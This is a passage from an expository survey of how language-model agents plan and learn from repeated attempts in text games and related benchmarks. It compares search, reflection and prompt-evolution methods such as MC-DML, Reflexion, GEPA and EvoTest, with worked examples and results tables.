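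Holding a rhyme ready across a line is rare among these open models, though information about the rhyme is common. Hanna and Ameisen mention a possible reason. In ordinary training on text, the network is given the correct next word even when it has failed to prepare for it, so it loses little by not planning. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output, where the model must continue from its earlier choices, may encourage planning more strongly. The leading models of 2026 are stronger than any model in these studies and may look further ahead. But the studies are about verse and short phrases, and none examines a model choosing a command in a game.

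### In written reasoning

A model can also predict consequences in writing. ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, gives the model worked examples in which short written thoughts alternate with actions and the game's replies, and the model continues in the same way. In the cellar game, it might write that the cellar could be dark and a lamp would help, take the lamp, read the reply, and then write that it should light the lamp before going down. On the household chores of ALFWorld, one of the tasks its developers tested, ReAct did better than prompting with actions alone.

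The thought about the dark cellar is a prediction, and the command after it is the one a planner would choose, but that doesn't show that the thought produced the command. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati argue that ReAct's gains come from examples in the prompt that resemble the task. ALFWorld has only six types of chore, so an example can show the same type that the model faces. A model that has just read how to heat an egg and put it on a table can heat a potato by following the same steps with a different noun.

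An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by keeping the thoughts but taking the examples from another type of chore, or by keeping the examples but replacing their thoughts with irrelevant ones. If the thoughts help the model, the first change should do little harm and the second a good deal. If the examples help because they resemble the task, the opposite should happen. The objection concerns only what a particular prompt contributes, so even if it is right, a model might still plan in writing under other conditions.

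*MENSA* (Chang, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) has the model write further ahead than ReAct does. The prompt tells the model to keep going until the task is complete, so it writes its next action, then guesses the game's replies and its own later actions. If the task is to make sugar water, it might write that it moves sugar and then water to a cup, then mixes them. The harness carries out only the first action. It uses the rest, the forecast, to search records of earlier episodes for similar passages, which it adds to the prompt.

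With larger models such as GPT-4o-mini, this method beat the best earlier one by 15.8 points in ScienceWorld and by 40 points in NetHack. With the small model Phi-3-mini, the gain in ScienceWorld was 11.9 points. Chang and colleagues treat the forecasts as "sources of task-relevant signals rather than faithful simulations", because they often don't match what is available in the game. An inaccurate forecast can still help the player. For example, a forecast of pouring water into a cup can bring up a record of how to turn on the sink even if the game has no cup. This is not planning as defined earlier, because the model writes one forecast rather than comparing several. It also names its next action before it writes the forecast, so the forecast can influence only later choices.

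#### Planning problems with disguised names

Later models, called reasoning models, learn in training to write at length before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning amounts to planning by changing the names in a familiar planning problem. They usually choose BlocksWorld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. If a red block is on a blue one and the goal is to reverse them, the arm must unstack the red block, put it down, pick up the blue block and stack it on the red. Mystery BlocksWorld replaces the names of the blocks, the actions and the relations between them with nonsense words. The rules are unchanged, so a player that works out consequences from them can still find the solution.

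In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 3 Flash, several DeepSeek and Qwen models, and others on both versions, with 100 problems of 2 to 15 blocks. When the models wrote the plan themselves, performance dropped severely on the disguised version, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of "some extent of memorization". The disguise did little harm when the models instead translated each problem into a formal planning language and a conventional solver found the plan. The models could evidently understand the renamed rules well enough to translate them, but had difficulty finding a plan that obeyed them.

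Memorised solutions could explain the drop, but nonsense words also remove useful clues, as disguising *Zork I* can. Either way, the drop shows that the models weren't working from the stated rules alone.

Huang and colleagues also added a one-sentence restriction to the problems, for example that the arm must move the yellow block straight after the red one. This often cut the number of correct plans by half. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost about 30 per cent. When a problem had both a disguise and a restriction, the models lost at least two thirds of their remaining performance, even with the solver's help.

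Another of their problem sets, CoinCollector, is based on a text game in which the player searches a house of up to 11 rooms for a coin. The experimenters supplied the complete map, so the model had to find a route but didn't have to explore. Models that planned directly did better on this than on BlocksWorld, as one would expect with only two actions, moving and picking up. On a much larger version of BlocksWorld, with 50 blocks, every model except Gemini 3 Flash did much worse. So at least one model could already handle a long problem at the end of 2025, and the stronger models of 2026 may also do better on disguised problems.

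These results are only indirect evidence about text games. A BlocksWorld problem states every rule and the position of every block at the start, while an adventure game hides most of its rules and starting state. A model that fails with complete information may well fail without it. Success shows that a model can work out a plan in writing, but not that it would do so at the right time during a game.

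### In a search program around the model

A program can look ahead for the model, most commonly with Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a tree of possible futures, with a branch for each command, and estimates the value of a branch by playing on from it many times. *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2025) combines the method with GPT-3.5 in a system called MC-DML and tests it on nine Jericho games.

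Before each real move, MC-DML runs many simulations from the current position. In each one it goes down the tree by choosing, at every state *s*, the command *a* with the largest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* · *p*(*a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average discounted reward from earlier simulations that used this command here.
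- *N*(*s*) counts the visits to this state, and *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search chose this command in it.
- *p*(*a*) is the probability that GPT-3.5 gives the command. The model chooses from Jericho's list of valid commands, so it doesn't have to invent any.
- *C* is a constant that sets how much the second term counts.

The first term favours commands that have worked. The second favours commands that the model rates highly, but it shrinks for a command each time the search tries it. When the program reaches a command it hasn't tried before, it adds a branch to the tree, plays random valid commands up to a limit, and uses the result to update *Q* and *N* along the path back to the start. After the last simulation, the program returns to the real game and plays the command with the highest *Q*.

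GPT-3.5 bases its probabilities on two kinds of memory. One holds the previous observation, the previous command and the current observation. The other holds short pieces of advice, which GPT-3.5 writes after reading the transcript of a simulation that ended in the player's death. The prompt for later simulations from the same position includes up to three of these pieces.

#### One pass through the cellar game

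Suppose the player is in the kitchen with two valid commands, "go down" and "take lamp". *C* is 10, and the model gives "go down" a probability of 0.7 and "take lamp" 0.3. At first every term in the formula is zero, so the commands tie. Say the program goes down, plays on at random in the dark, and dies. The reward is 0, and *N* is now 1 for both the kitchen and "go down".

GPT-3.5 now writes a lesson, perhaps that the player needs a light before entering the cellar. Suppose that this changes its probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8. The scores for the second simulation, with and without the lesson, are:

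| Command | Score without the lesson | Score with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Go down | 10 × 0.7 × 1 / 2 = 3.5 | 10 × 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 1.0 |
| Take lamp | 10 × 0.3 × 1 / 1 = 3.0 | 10 × 0.8 × 1 / 1 = 8.0 |

With the lesson, the program takes the lamp instead of going down, where it may well die again. If it then happens to light the lamp, go down and take the treasure during random play, the discounted reward is 7.29, as before. This becomes the *Q* of "take lamp". In the third simulation "take lamp" scores about 12.9 and "go down" about 1.4, so the program explores "take lamp" further.

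The lesson prevented one death here. Without it, a second death would have lowered the score of "go down" to 3.3 and raised that of "take lamp" to 4.2, so the program would have tried the lamp on the third simulation anyway. In a real game, with more commands at each step and more steps between rewards, such lessons prevent more deaths.

Shi and colleagues describe almost the same situation in *Zork I*. Opening a trapdoor earns points quickly but then leads to death in the dark, while taking the lantern earns no points at first. In their example, GPT-3.5 wrote the advice "Ensure you have a light source before entering dark areas". After 350 trials of the seven commands they list, taking the lantern had an average value of 14.26 and opening the trapdoor 4.41. In the version without lessons, opening the trapdoor had the higher value, 13.02 compared with 12.66 for taking the lantern, and the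 player chose it.

#### What the search adds

The table shows the points scored in each game by MC-DML and three other methods: GPT-3.5 playing alone, GPT-3.5 writing itself advice between attempts but not searching, and MC-LAVE-RL, the strongest earlier search method in the comparison, which uses no large language model. The MC-DML scores are averages of three runs.

| Game | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with advice | MC-LAVE-RL | MC-DML |
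|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 0 | 5 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| Deephome | 1 | 1 | 35 | 67 |
| Ludicorp | 4 | 4 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| Pentari | 5 | 5 | 68 | 70 |
| Detective | 30 | 30 | 330 | 346.7 |
| Library | 6 | 6 | 19 | 21 |
| Balances | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Temple | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ztuu | 0 | 5 | 7 | 23.7 |

MC-DML beat or matched MC-LAVE-RL in eight of the nine games with a single round, whereas MC-LAVE-RL went through four rounds of search and training. It also beat GPT-3.5 alone by a wide margin in seven games. That second comparison favours MC-DML, because its search tries commands hundreds of times before each move, while GPT-3.5 alone plays each command without trying it first. MC-DML's 48.7 points in *Zork I* are only about 14 per cent of the 350 available.

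In four games, Shi and colleagues then removed parts of the system, including a rule that makes the search go deeper when it has found no reward.

| Version | Zork I | Deephome | Detective | Ztuu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 48.7 | 67 | 346.7 | 23.7 |
| Without lessons from deaths | 38.3 | 62.7 | 326.7 | 20.7 |
| Without the deeper search | 48 | 67.4 | 334 | 7.8 |
| Without lessons or deeper search | 38 | 64.3 | 323.3 | 7 |
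| Without either memory or deeper search | 31.7 | 51 | 320 | 6.3 |

Removing the lessons lowered the score in every game. In *Zork I* the score fell by about ten points, which is large compared with the variation between runs. In Ztuu the depth of the search mattered far more than the lessons did. Even the most reduced version earned 31.7 points in *Zork I*, where GPT-3.5 alone earned none, so most of the improvement over the model came from searching.

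GPT-3.5's contribution without its memories is less clear. PUCT-RL, an older search method that uses no large language model, earned 31.9 points in *Zork I* in its first round, about the same as the reduced version of MC-DML. In that game, GPT-3.5's knowledge of the world seems to have helped the search only when the model also had a record of what had just happened and what had gone wrong before.

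These results are good evidence that planning improves play in text games, but the predictions come from the game rather than the language model. MC-DML uses a copy of the game as its world model, running a command to see what it does and then returning to the earlier state. GPT-3.5 identifies promising commands and generates comments on the player's deaths.

### Could the model's predictions replace the game?

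Many tasks can't be rewound, so the search would have to rely on the model accurately predicting the state each command leads to. Small errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous one. If each prediction is right 92 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of ten is completely right only 43 per cent of the time.

Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, tested whether models can predict the result of a single action in planning problems described in words. These problems are simpler than text games because the description includes the complete state. The model reads the state and an action, then writes the next state, and it succeeds if any of up to five guesses is right. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, GPT-5.4 succeeded every time and a small Llama model, with 8 billion weights,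 succeeded in 95 per cent of cases. In Ferry, where a boat carries one car at a time, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 56 per cent of cases and the small Llama in 2 per cent.

When GPT-5.4 only had to pick the true next state from 128 candidates, it was right 92 per cent of the time in Logistics and 44 per cent in Ferry. So a model's accuracy in one small world is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. A small network trained by Shlomi and colleagues scored higher, at 96.3 and 99 per cent, and used a tiny fraction of the computation. But the network had trained on other moves from the same problems. Its accuracy was close to chance on kinds of problem it hadn't seen, so it would be no use to a player starting an unfamiliar game.

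*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Qwen-3.8-Max and Kimi K3, on simulated worlds that keep changing on their own. Each model predicts which details will change and to what values. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses a change or predicts one that doesn't happen.

| What the model knew | Range of F1 over the eight models |
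|---|---|
| Detailed rules, no feedback | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| Brief descriptions of the rules, no feedback | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Brief descriptions, with the true changes shown after each action | 0.16 to 0.53 |

Chen and colleagues take the drop in the second row to mean that models depend on the text of the rules and haven't mastered how the world works. That is a little harsh, because no one can calculate an exact value from a rule that leaves out the numbers. The models were better at predicting which rules would take effect, with scores of 0.28 to 0.50. The third row is the closest to a text game, where the player doesn't know the rules but gets a reply after each command. The feedback helped the models a great deal in predicting the next step but not distant ones. The best score for predicting the world 48 time units ahead was 0.225, averaged over detailed and brief rules. The test includes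 no Claude or GPT-6 models, so stronger models may predict better.

A search that relied on predictions like these would often compare futures that can't happen. The model could instead write the rules as a program and correct the program whenever the game behaves differently, as some players of the ARC-AGI-3 games do.

For text games, the best evidence of planning comes from the search program. Shi and colleagues tested it on text games, and scores fell when they removed parts of it. This is evidence that a program, a language model and a game that can be rewound can plan together, but not that the model can plan alone. A model is more likely to plan by itself in its written reasoning, but the evidence for this comes mostly from block puzzles and from methods whose gains have other explanations. Evidence from inside the network, for text games, shows only that models keep track of where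 things are.

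## How does a model revise its own prompt between attempts?

A model that can't return to an earlier point in a game can often still restart it, and it can revise its prompt between episodes. Most later methods follow the pattern of two designs from 2023. In Meta-Prompt the model replaces its instructions, and in Reflexion it adds to them.

### Meta-Prompt

Noah Goodman described Meta-Prompt in a 2023 blog post. LangChain's *Meta-Prompt*, a guide to building the system with the LangChain software library, reproduces the design and adds working code. The loop has four steps:

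1. The assistant starts with no instructions.
2. It talks with a user, who makes requests and comments on the replies. This conversation is the episode.
3. When the episode ends, a model reads the conversation together with a fixed meta-prompt. It writes a critique of the assistant, then a new set of instructions.
4. The program discards the conversation and starts a new episode with the new instructions.

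Only the instructions carry over to the next attempt, so Goodman tells the model in the meta-prompt to summarise anything important in them, and adds, "Don't forget any important details in the current Instructions!"

In LangChain's example, the user asks for an argument that people should always eat pasta with olives. The user objects that the answer is not a poem, then that it is not "piratey enough", and declares the task a failure. The reflector writes new instructions to argue for pasta with olives "in the form of a poem or pirate-speak". The next episode opens with a pirate poem, and the user accepts a shorter version two replies later.

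The new instructions helped, but they have two faults. The user had complained about both the form and the style, but the reflector joined them with "or". It also copied the pasta into the instructions, which makes them useless for any other request. LangChain's code passes the conversation to the reflector but not the current instructions, so the reflector can't preserve an old detail unless the latest conversation reveals it.

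### Reflexion

Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, left the actor's instructions alone and gave it a memory. Their loop adds an evaluator, which judges each attempt:

1. The actor plays an episode after reading the task and its memory, which is empty at first.
2. The evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. After a failure, the reflector reads the transcript, the verdict and its own earlier reflections. It writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
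4. The program adds this reflection to the memory, resets the game and lets the actor try again.
5. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the trials run out.

The household games of ALFWorld report only whether the player has finished the task, so the evaluator has to detect when an attempt is failing. In one version, a simple rule triggers a reflection if the actor repeats an action and gets the same reply for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions.

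The memory keeps only the last one to three reflections, because the models of the time could not handle long prompts. If it keeps three, a lesson is dropped after three more failed attempts unless a later reflection repeats it.

### Good and bad lessons in the cellar game

Suppose the actor in the cellar game starts with the system prompt "You are playing a text game. Score as many points as you can." It reads about the kitchen, the lamp and the stairs, and types "go down". The game replies that it is dark. The actor types "search the floor" and dies with no points.

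A good reflection looks further back than the last command. It might read: "I died because I stayed in a dark cellar without a light. There was a lamp on the kitchen table, and I left it there." The reflector then adds a line to the system prompt:

> Before going down to the cellar, take the lamp from the kitchen table and light it.

But the same transcript fits other explanations, and a reflector could as easily have chosen one of those.

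| What the reflector blames | Line it adds to the prompt | The next episode | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing light | "Take the lamp and light it before going down." | Takes the lamp, lights it, goes down, takes the treasure | 10 |
| Searching the floor | "Do not search the cellar floor." | Goes down, feels along the wall, dies | 0 |
| Going downstairs | "Never go down to the cellar." | Stays in the kitchen until the step limit | 0 |

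If the reflector wrongly blames the search, the actor soon dies again while doing something else, and the reflector can compare the two deaths and see that both happened in the dark. Blaming the stairs does more harm, because the actor never returns to the cellar and so no later transcript contradicts the rule. The actor also stops dying, which may look like progress. To correct the rule, the reflector would have to treat the score, still stuck at zero, as evidence against its own advice.

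A reflection can help even when it is wrong about the cause of a failure. In an example from Shinn and colleagues, the actor has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds both on the first desk and picks up the mug, but then walks to a second desk and fails to switch on the lamp from there. The reflector writes that the actor should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and adds that the lamp is on the first desk. On the next attempt the actor goes to the first desk, takes the mug first, as before, and switches on the lamp. The reflection helped by giving the lamp's location, not through its advice about order, so a better second attempt does not show that the reflector found the real mistake.

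Later designs differ mainly in how they keep a good lesson and how they get rid of a bad one.

### Rewriting the memory or editing it

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, have the model write out its whole memory afresh each time, much as Meta-Prompt does with instructions. They use it on a series of different questions rather than on repeated attempts at one. After the model has answered question *xᵢ* with the help of memory *Mᵢ*, it acts as a curator and produces the next memory:

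*Mᵢ₊₁* = Cur(*Mᵢ*, *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Here *yᵢ* is the model's answer. The curator has to decide what to save without being told whether the answer was right. It may save advice, worked solutions or program code. In the Game of 24, the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o wrote a program that tries every combination, then saved and reused it, and its success rate rose from 10 to 93 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and rose only from 12 to 14 per cent, because it had found nothing worth saving.

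Writing everything out again is also risky. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the curator sometimes replaced the old entries with a phrase such as "Previous content [...] preserved", so the entries were not available in the next attempt.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more severe loss when Dynamic Cheatsheet was run on AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated apps. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next rewrite the memory shrank to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model scored without any memory. This is a single case, but the same thing could happen with any method that requires a model to reproduce a long text to keep it.

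Zhang and colleagues' own method, known as ACE, stores lessons as separate items. Each item has an identifying number, a short text, and two counters for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. An update works like this:

1. The actor attempts a task and notes which items helped and which misled it.
2. The reflector reads the attempt and draws lessons from it, which it can refine over several rounds.
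3. A curator turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items.
4. An ordinary program, not a language model, merges these into the list. It also removes near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

If the lamp rule is item 7, the program keeps it by leaving that item unchanged. A bad item, such as "Never go down to the cellar", is harder to deal with because it will collect harmful marks only if the actor or the reflector identifies it as the reason for the low score.

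As a list of lessons grows, the important one can also become harder to find. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes and can pick out what is relevant. The TextQuests transcripts are a reason for caution, because models with the whole history in their context still misremembered where they had dropped things. Suzgun and colleagues also tested a memory that keeps everything. On 30 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11 with an empty memory, 8 with all its earlier questions and answers pasted in, and 15 with a curated memory. The sample is small, and raw answers are not the same as a list of lessons, but the results suggest that more text can make a model worse. Zhang and colleagues accept that some tasks need very little text, and that a single reusable rule may be enough for the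 Game of 24.

### Rules drawn from many attempts

A model can rarely tell from one failed episode which actions mattered. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore have a model compare episodes. They use Reflexion to collect repeated attempts at a set of training tasks, then show the model either a failure and a success at the same task or several successes at different tasks. In the cellar game, comparing a failure with a success would make the cause much easier to find, because the actor went down the stairs both times but carried a lit lamp only when it succeeded.

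The model revises a list of rules by adding a rule, editing one, or voting for or against one. A new rule starts with a count of two. An edit or a vote in favour adds one, a vote against subtracts one, and the program deletes the rule when its count reaches zero. The program could delete a new rule such as "Never go down to the cellar" after two comparisons with runs in which the actor went down and won.

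The list of rules stays fixed after training. The actor gets one attempt at each new task, and its prompt contains every rule and records of the most similar past successes.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the model the written reflections along with the transcripts. On questions that the actor answered by searching Wikipedia, this cut the success rate from 39 to 29 per cent, close to the 28 per cent achieved by an actor with no rules. They suspect that some reflections contained invented details that misled the model as it drew up the rules. A reflection may therefore be a worse source for rules than the transcript it came from.

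*MetaReflection* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) builds a list of rules from reflections and tests each new list before keeping it. The program runs the actor on a batch of four training tasks and collects a reflection on each failure. A model then combines these reflections with the existing rules into a new list, worded generally so that it doesn't refer to any one case. The program tries the new list on the same batch and on five other tasks, and returns to the old list if the new one does not do better. It makes up to three attempts per batch.

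The test exists partly because general rules can become too vague. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a rule is to include a person's profession when searching for that person, and the advice in a later reflection is to add the release date when searching for a film. The model may merge the two into advice to add "secondary keywords" about whatever it is looking for, which a weaker actor may fail to apply to a person. In the cellar game, "take the lamp" could become "prepare before entering new areas", which is true but doesn't mention a light.

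### Breeding prompts

A system can also keep many prompts at once and replace the lower-scoring ones. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2024) starts with a population of prompts for one kind of problem, such as school arithmetic. The program picks two at random and scores each on 100 training questions. A language model then writes a variation of the better prompt, which replaces the worse one.

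The instruction for writing the variation is called a mutation prompt, and one example is "Change this instruction to make it more fun". If *P* is the task prompt and *M* the mutation prompt, the new task prompt is

*P′* = LLM(*M* + *P*)

where LLM stands for the language model's reply and the plus sign means joining the two texts. The basic step therefore doesn't use any record of what went wrong. The program simply tries variations and keeps those that score well. It also varies the mutation prompts in the same way, with a further instruction *H*, so that *M′* = LLM(*H* + *M*). The instructions for revising prompts thus change along with the prompts.

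Because prompts are selected by score, one can be chosen even if no one can explain why it works. On one set of arithmetic problems, Promptbreeder arrived at the prompt "SOLUTION:". That prompt scored 83.9 per cent, compared with 80.2 per cent for a rival method's prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine selection with reflection. Their program divides the training tasks into one set for learning and another for comparing prompts, then repeats these steps:

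1. It picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. It runs the system with that prompt on a small batch of learning tasks.
3. A reflector reads the transcripts, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score rises, it adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole comparison set.

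The program does not always choose the prompt with the best average for further work. It chooses among prompts that are best on at least one comparison task, and favours those that lead on more tasks. Suppose that three prompts have these scores in two games:

| Prompt | Cellar game | River game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The program would develop A or B next, with equal probability, because each contains something that works better than anything else in the pool. It would not develop C, even though C has the best average and is the prompt it would return if it stopped now. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always developing the best prompt so far. On four tasks with a small Qwen model, their rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, and the simpler rule by 6.1. The simpler rule tended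 to use up its attempts on small changes to one idea.

### Changing more than the prompt

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, designed their system for repeated play of a single Jericho game. After each episode, a model called the evolver reads the transcript and proposes several new versions of the whole player. Each version has four parts:

- The prompt contains the strategy and rules for the actor.
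- The memory lists commands that raised the score, with the situations in which they did so, and patterns of play that led nowhere.
- The settings include the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. If the actor went in circles, the evolver can raise it to get more varied commands.
- The routines determine when the actor consults its memory. They include a small Python function that turns the long history into a note of the latest milestone, such as finding a map.

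So if the actor dies in the cellar, the evolver can add advice about the lamp, and if it later lights the lamp and finds the treasure, the memory will record the command that earned the points. The program then chooses which version *χ* should play the next episode by picking the one with the largest value of

*μ*(*χ*) + *β* · √(log *N* / (1 + *n*(*χ*)))

The symbols have the following meanings:

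- *μ*(*χ*) is the version's average score so far.
- *N* is the number of episodes completed, and *n*(*χ*) is how many of them this version played.
- *β* sets how strongly the program favours versions it has seldom tried.

The formula balances past success against novelty, much as the search formula in MC-DML does. When He and colleagues replaced this rule with a greedy choice of the top scorer, a version that had been lucky once could keep being chosen, and scores sometimes dropped sharply. They say their rule lets the system return to a reliable parent. But as written, the choice includes only the version that has just played and its new offspring, so the program could return to an older version only if it kept those available too.

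The nine designs compare as follows.

| Design | What the next attempt can use | How it changes | What can remove a bad lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Prompt | The instructions | A model rewrites them all | The next rewrite |
| Reflexion | Fixed instructions and recent reflections | The reflector adds one after each failure | Newer reflections push it out |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | A memory of advice, solutions and code | A model rewrites it all | The next rewrite |
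| ACE | A list of numbered lessons | A model proposes changes to single items, and a program merges them | Harmful marks and later edits |
| ExpeL | Rules and similar past successes | A model adds, edits and votes | A count of zero |
| MetaReflection | A list of general rules | A model merges in new reflections | A test against the old list |
| Promptbreeder | The surviving prompts | A model varies the winner of each pair | A low score |
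| GEPA | A prompt from the pool | A reflector rewrites one prompt at a time | A test on a small batch, then comparison with the pool |
| EvoTest | Prompt, memory, settings and routines | A model proposes new versions of the whole player | A low average score |

### What selection needs

Selecting prompts by score is the best protection against a persuasive but mistaken reflection. A prompt with the rule "Never go down to the cellar" scores zero and loses to one that scores 10, however sensible the reasoning behind the rule. But selection can only use differences that show up in the score. An actor that takes the lamp but doesn't light it scores zero, the same as one that never leaves the kitchen. A reflector that reads the transcript can distinguish the two, which is a good reason to combine reflection with selection, as GEPA and EvoTest do.

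Choosing between prompts also takes many attempts. Suppose a model wins a game 20 per cent of the time with its old prompt and 40 per cent with a new one. If it plays once with each, the new prompt does better in only 32 per cent of comparisons (0.4 × 0.8), does worse in 12 per cent and ties in the rest. On six tasks, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, and Agrawal and colleagues report that most of these were used to compare prompts rather than to learn from failures. At 500 commands per attempt, 1,839 attempts at a game like *Zork* would take more than 900,000 commands.

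Revision can make results worse when there is no reliable score. Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its solutions to 50 hard programming problems. It solved 60 per cent without Reflexion and 68 per cent when it could reflect on the results of tests it had written. When it reflected without running any tests, it solved only 52 per cent, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept changing it. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on labelling terms in financial documents. ACE raised accuracy from 70.7 to 76.7 per cent when the reflector saw the correct labels after each answer, but lowered it to 67.3 per cent when the reflector didn't see them.

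*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with agents that can attempt each task only once, as in work where actions have lasting consequences. Such an agent can still write reflections and edit a list of lessons, but it can't try the old and new prompts on the same task. If it compares them on different tasks, the new prompt may score higher only because its tasks were easier.

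## Do agents score higher after revising their prompts?

An agent that fails a task, reflects on the failure and then succeeds may have succeeded because of the reflection or simply because it had a second try. If each independent try succeeds half the time, an agent that learns nothing will solve 50 per cent of its tasks on the first try, 75 per cent within two tries and 87.5 per cent within three (1 − 0.5³). A chart of the cumulative share of tasks solved would therefore rise steeply even without learning.

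Retrying usually gains less than this, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half also starts at 50 per cent, but it stays there however often it tries. Experimenters therefore can't work out the effect of retrying from the first-try rate, and have to measure it by giving a second agent the same number of attempts but no text from the earlier ones.

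*DecompGym* (2026), which tests models on designing algorithms for splitting up optimisation problems, shows why reflection should be compared with a plain retry. In the 119 reported cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with a reflection solved 94 and one plain retry solved 67. Without the plain retry, all 94 successes would have seemed to come from reflection. After ten attempts, reflection's lead had shrunk from 27 cases to 7, so it mostly helped models succeed sooner.

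Other comparisons test why reflections help. One gives the agent the raw transcripts of its earlier attempts, which contain the same information without the written lesson. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) describes a control that gives the agent feedback on another agent's failure at the same task. If this helps as much as feedback on the agent's own failure, the content of the feedback doesn't explain the improvement. The choice of score also matters, because an agent that gets worse can score lower in each episode, but the total number of tasks it has solved so far can't fall.

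### Reflexion on household chores

Shinn and colleagues (2023) compared reflection with retrying alone. Their agent, GPT-3 with ReAct's written thoughts, attempted 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 trials. In the control runs, the same rule for detecting a failing attempt reset the game, but the agent wrote no reflection. With reflection, the agent solved 130 tasks, a success rate about 22 percentage points higher than with retries alone, which stopped helping between the sixth and seventh trials. When it only retried, the agent also kept acting as if it held objects it had never picked up. Reflection almost eliminated this mistake.

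Reflexion tested revised prompts on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Adding a reflection raised the score by 8 points more than adding only the transcript of the last attempt. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Reflexion found no improvement and stopped after four trials.

These were good results for the time, but a later rerun was much less favourable. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini six trials at 134 ALFWorld tasks. All versions of the agent shared a first trial, in which 76 tasks were completed, so no version began with better luck.

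| What the agent saw after the first trial | Tasks solved within six trials (%) |
|---|---|
| No reflections | 74.6 |
| Its reflections before every trial | 76.1 |
| Its reflections with a 75 per cent chance before each trial | 81.3 |

If every task had been equally hard, six independent tries would have solved about 99 per cent of them. Plain retrying solved far fewer, and constant reflection solved only two more tasks than plain retrying. Reflection changed which tasks the agent solved more than how many it solved. The reflecting agent solved 15 tasks that the retrying agent missed, but failed 13 that the retrying agent solved.

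The agent that always saw its reflections made no further progress after the third trial. Bai and colleagues suggest that an incomplete account of a failure can keep the agent on the wrong route. Occasionally withholding the reflections lets it make a fresh attempt, in which it might find another route.

On HotPotQA, retrying scored 50 per cent and constant reflection scored 49. Retrying alone corrected 14 of the agent's initial wrong answers, whereas it corrected none in the controls run by Shinn and colleagues. How much retrying helps evidently depends on the model and the set-up, so a control run from one paper can't replace one from another.

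Bai and colleagues also ran three newer models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks. Reflexion beat plain retrying in four of the six combinations and lost in two. Its effect on WebShop ranged from a gain of 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano to a loss of 4 with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Only their own method, which has a model weigh several explanations of the failure and divide the remaining trials among them, beat plain retrying in all six.

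### Fifty episodes of the same game

In longer text games, an agent can improve without winning, so a score per episode is more informative than a count of wins. He et al. had agents play each of six Jericho games for 50 episodes of up to 110 steps, always from the same starting position. They divided the points earned over all 50 episodes by the most an agent could have earned. An agent does well on this measure only if it improves early and keeps playing well.

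The table gives that share as a percentage. The actor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, except for GRPO, which used Qwen3-32B. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights.

| Method | Detective | Library | Zork I | Zork III | Balances | Temple | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 21 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Raw transcripts of earlier episodes | 25 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
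| Running summary of earlier episodes | 45 | 33 | 12 | 15 | 25 | 21 | 25 |
| GRPO | 55 | 38 | 7 | 22 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Reflexion | 58 | 41 | 9 | 25 | 30 | 29 | 32 |
| Promptbreeder | 63 | 47 | 10 | 29 | 23 | 30 | 34 |
| EvoTest | 94 | 77 | 14 | 35 | 32 | 31 | 47 |

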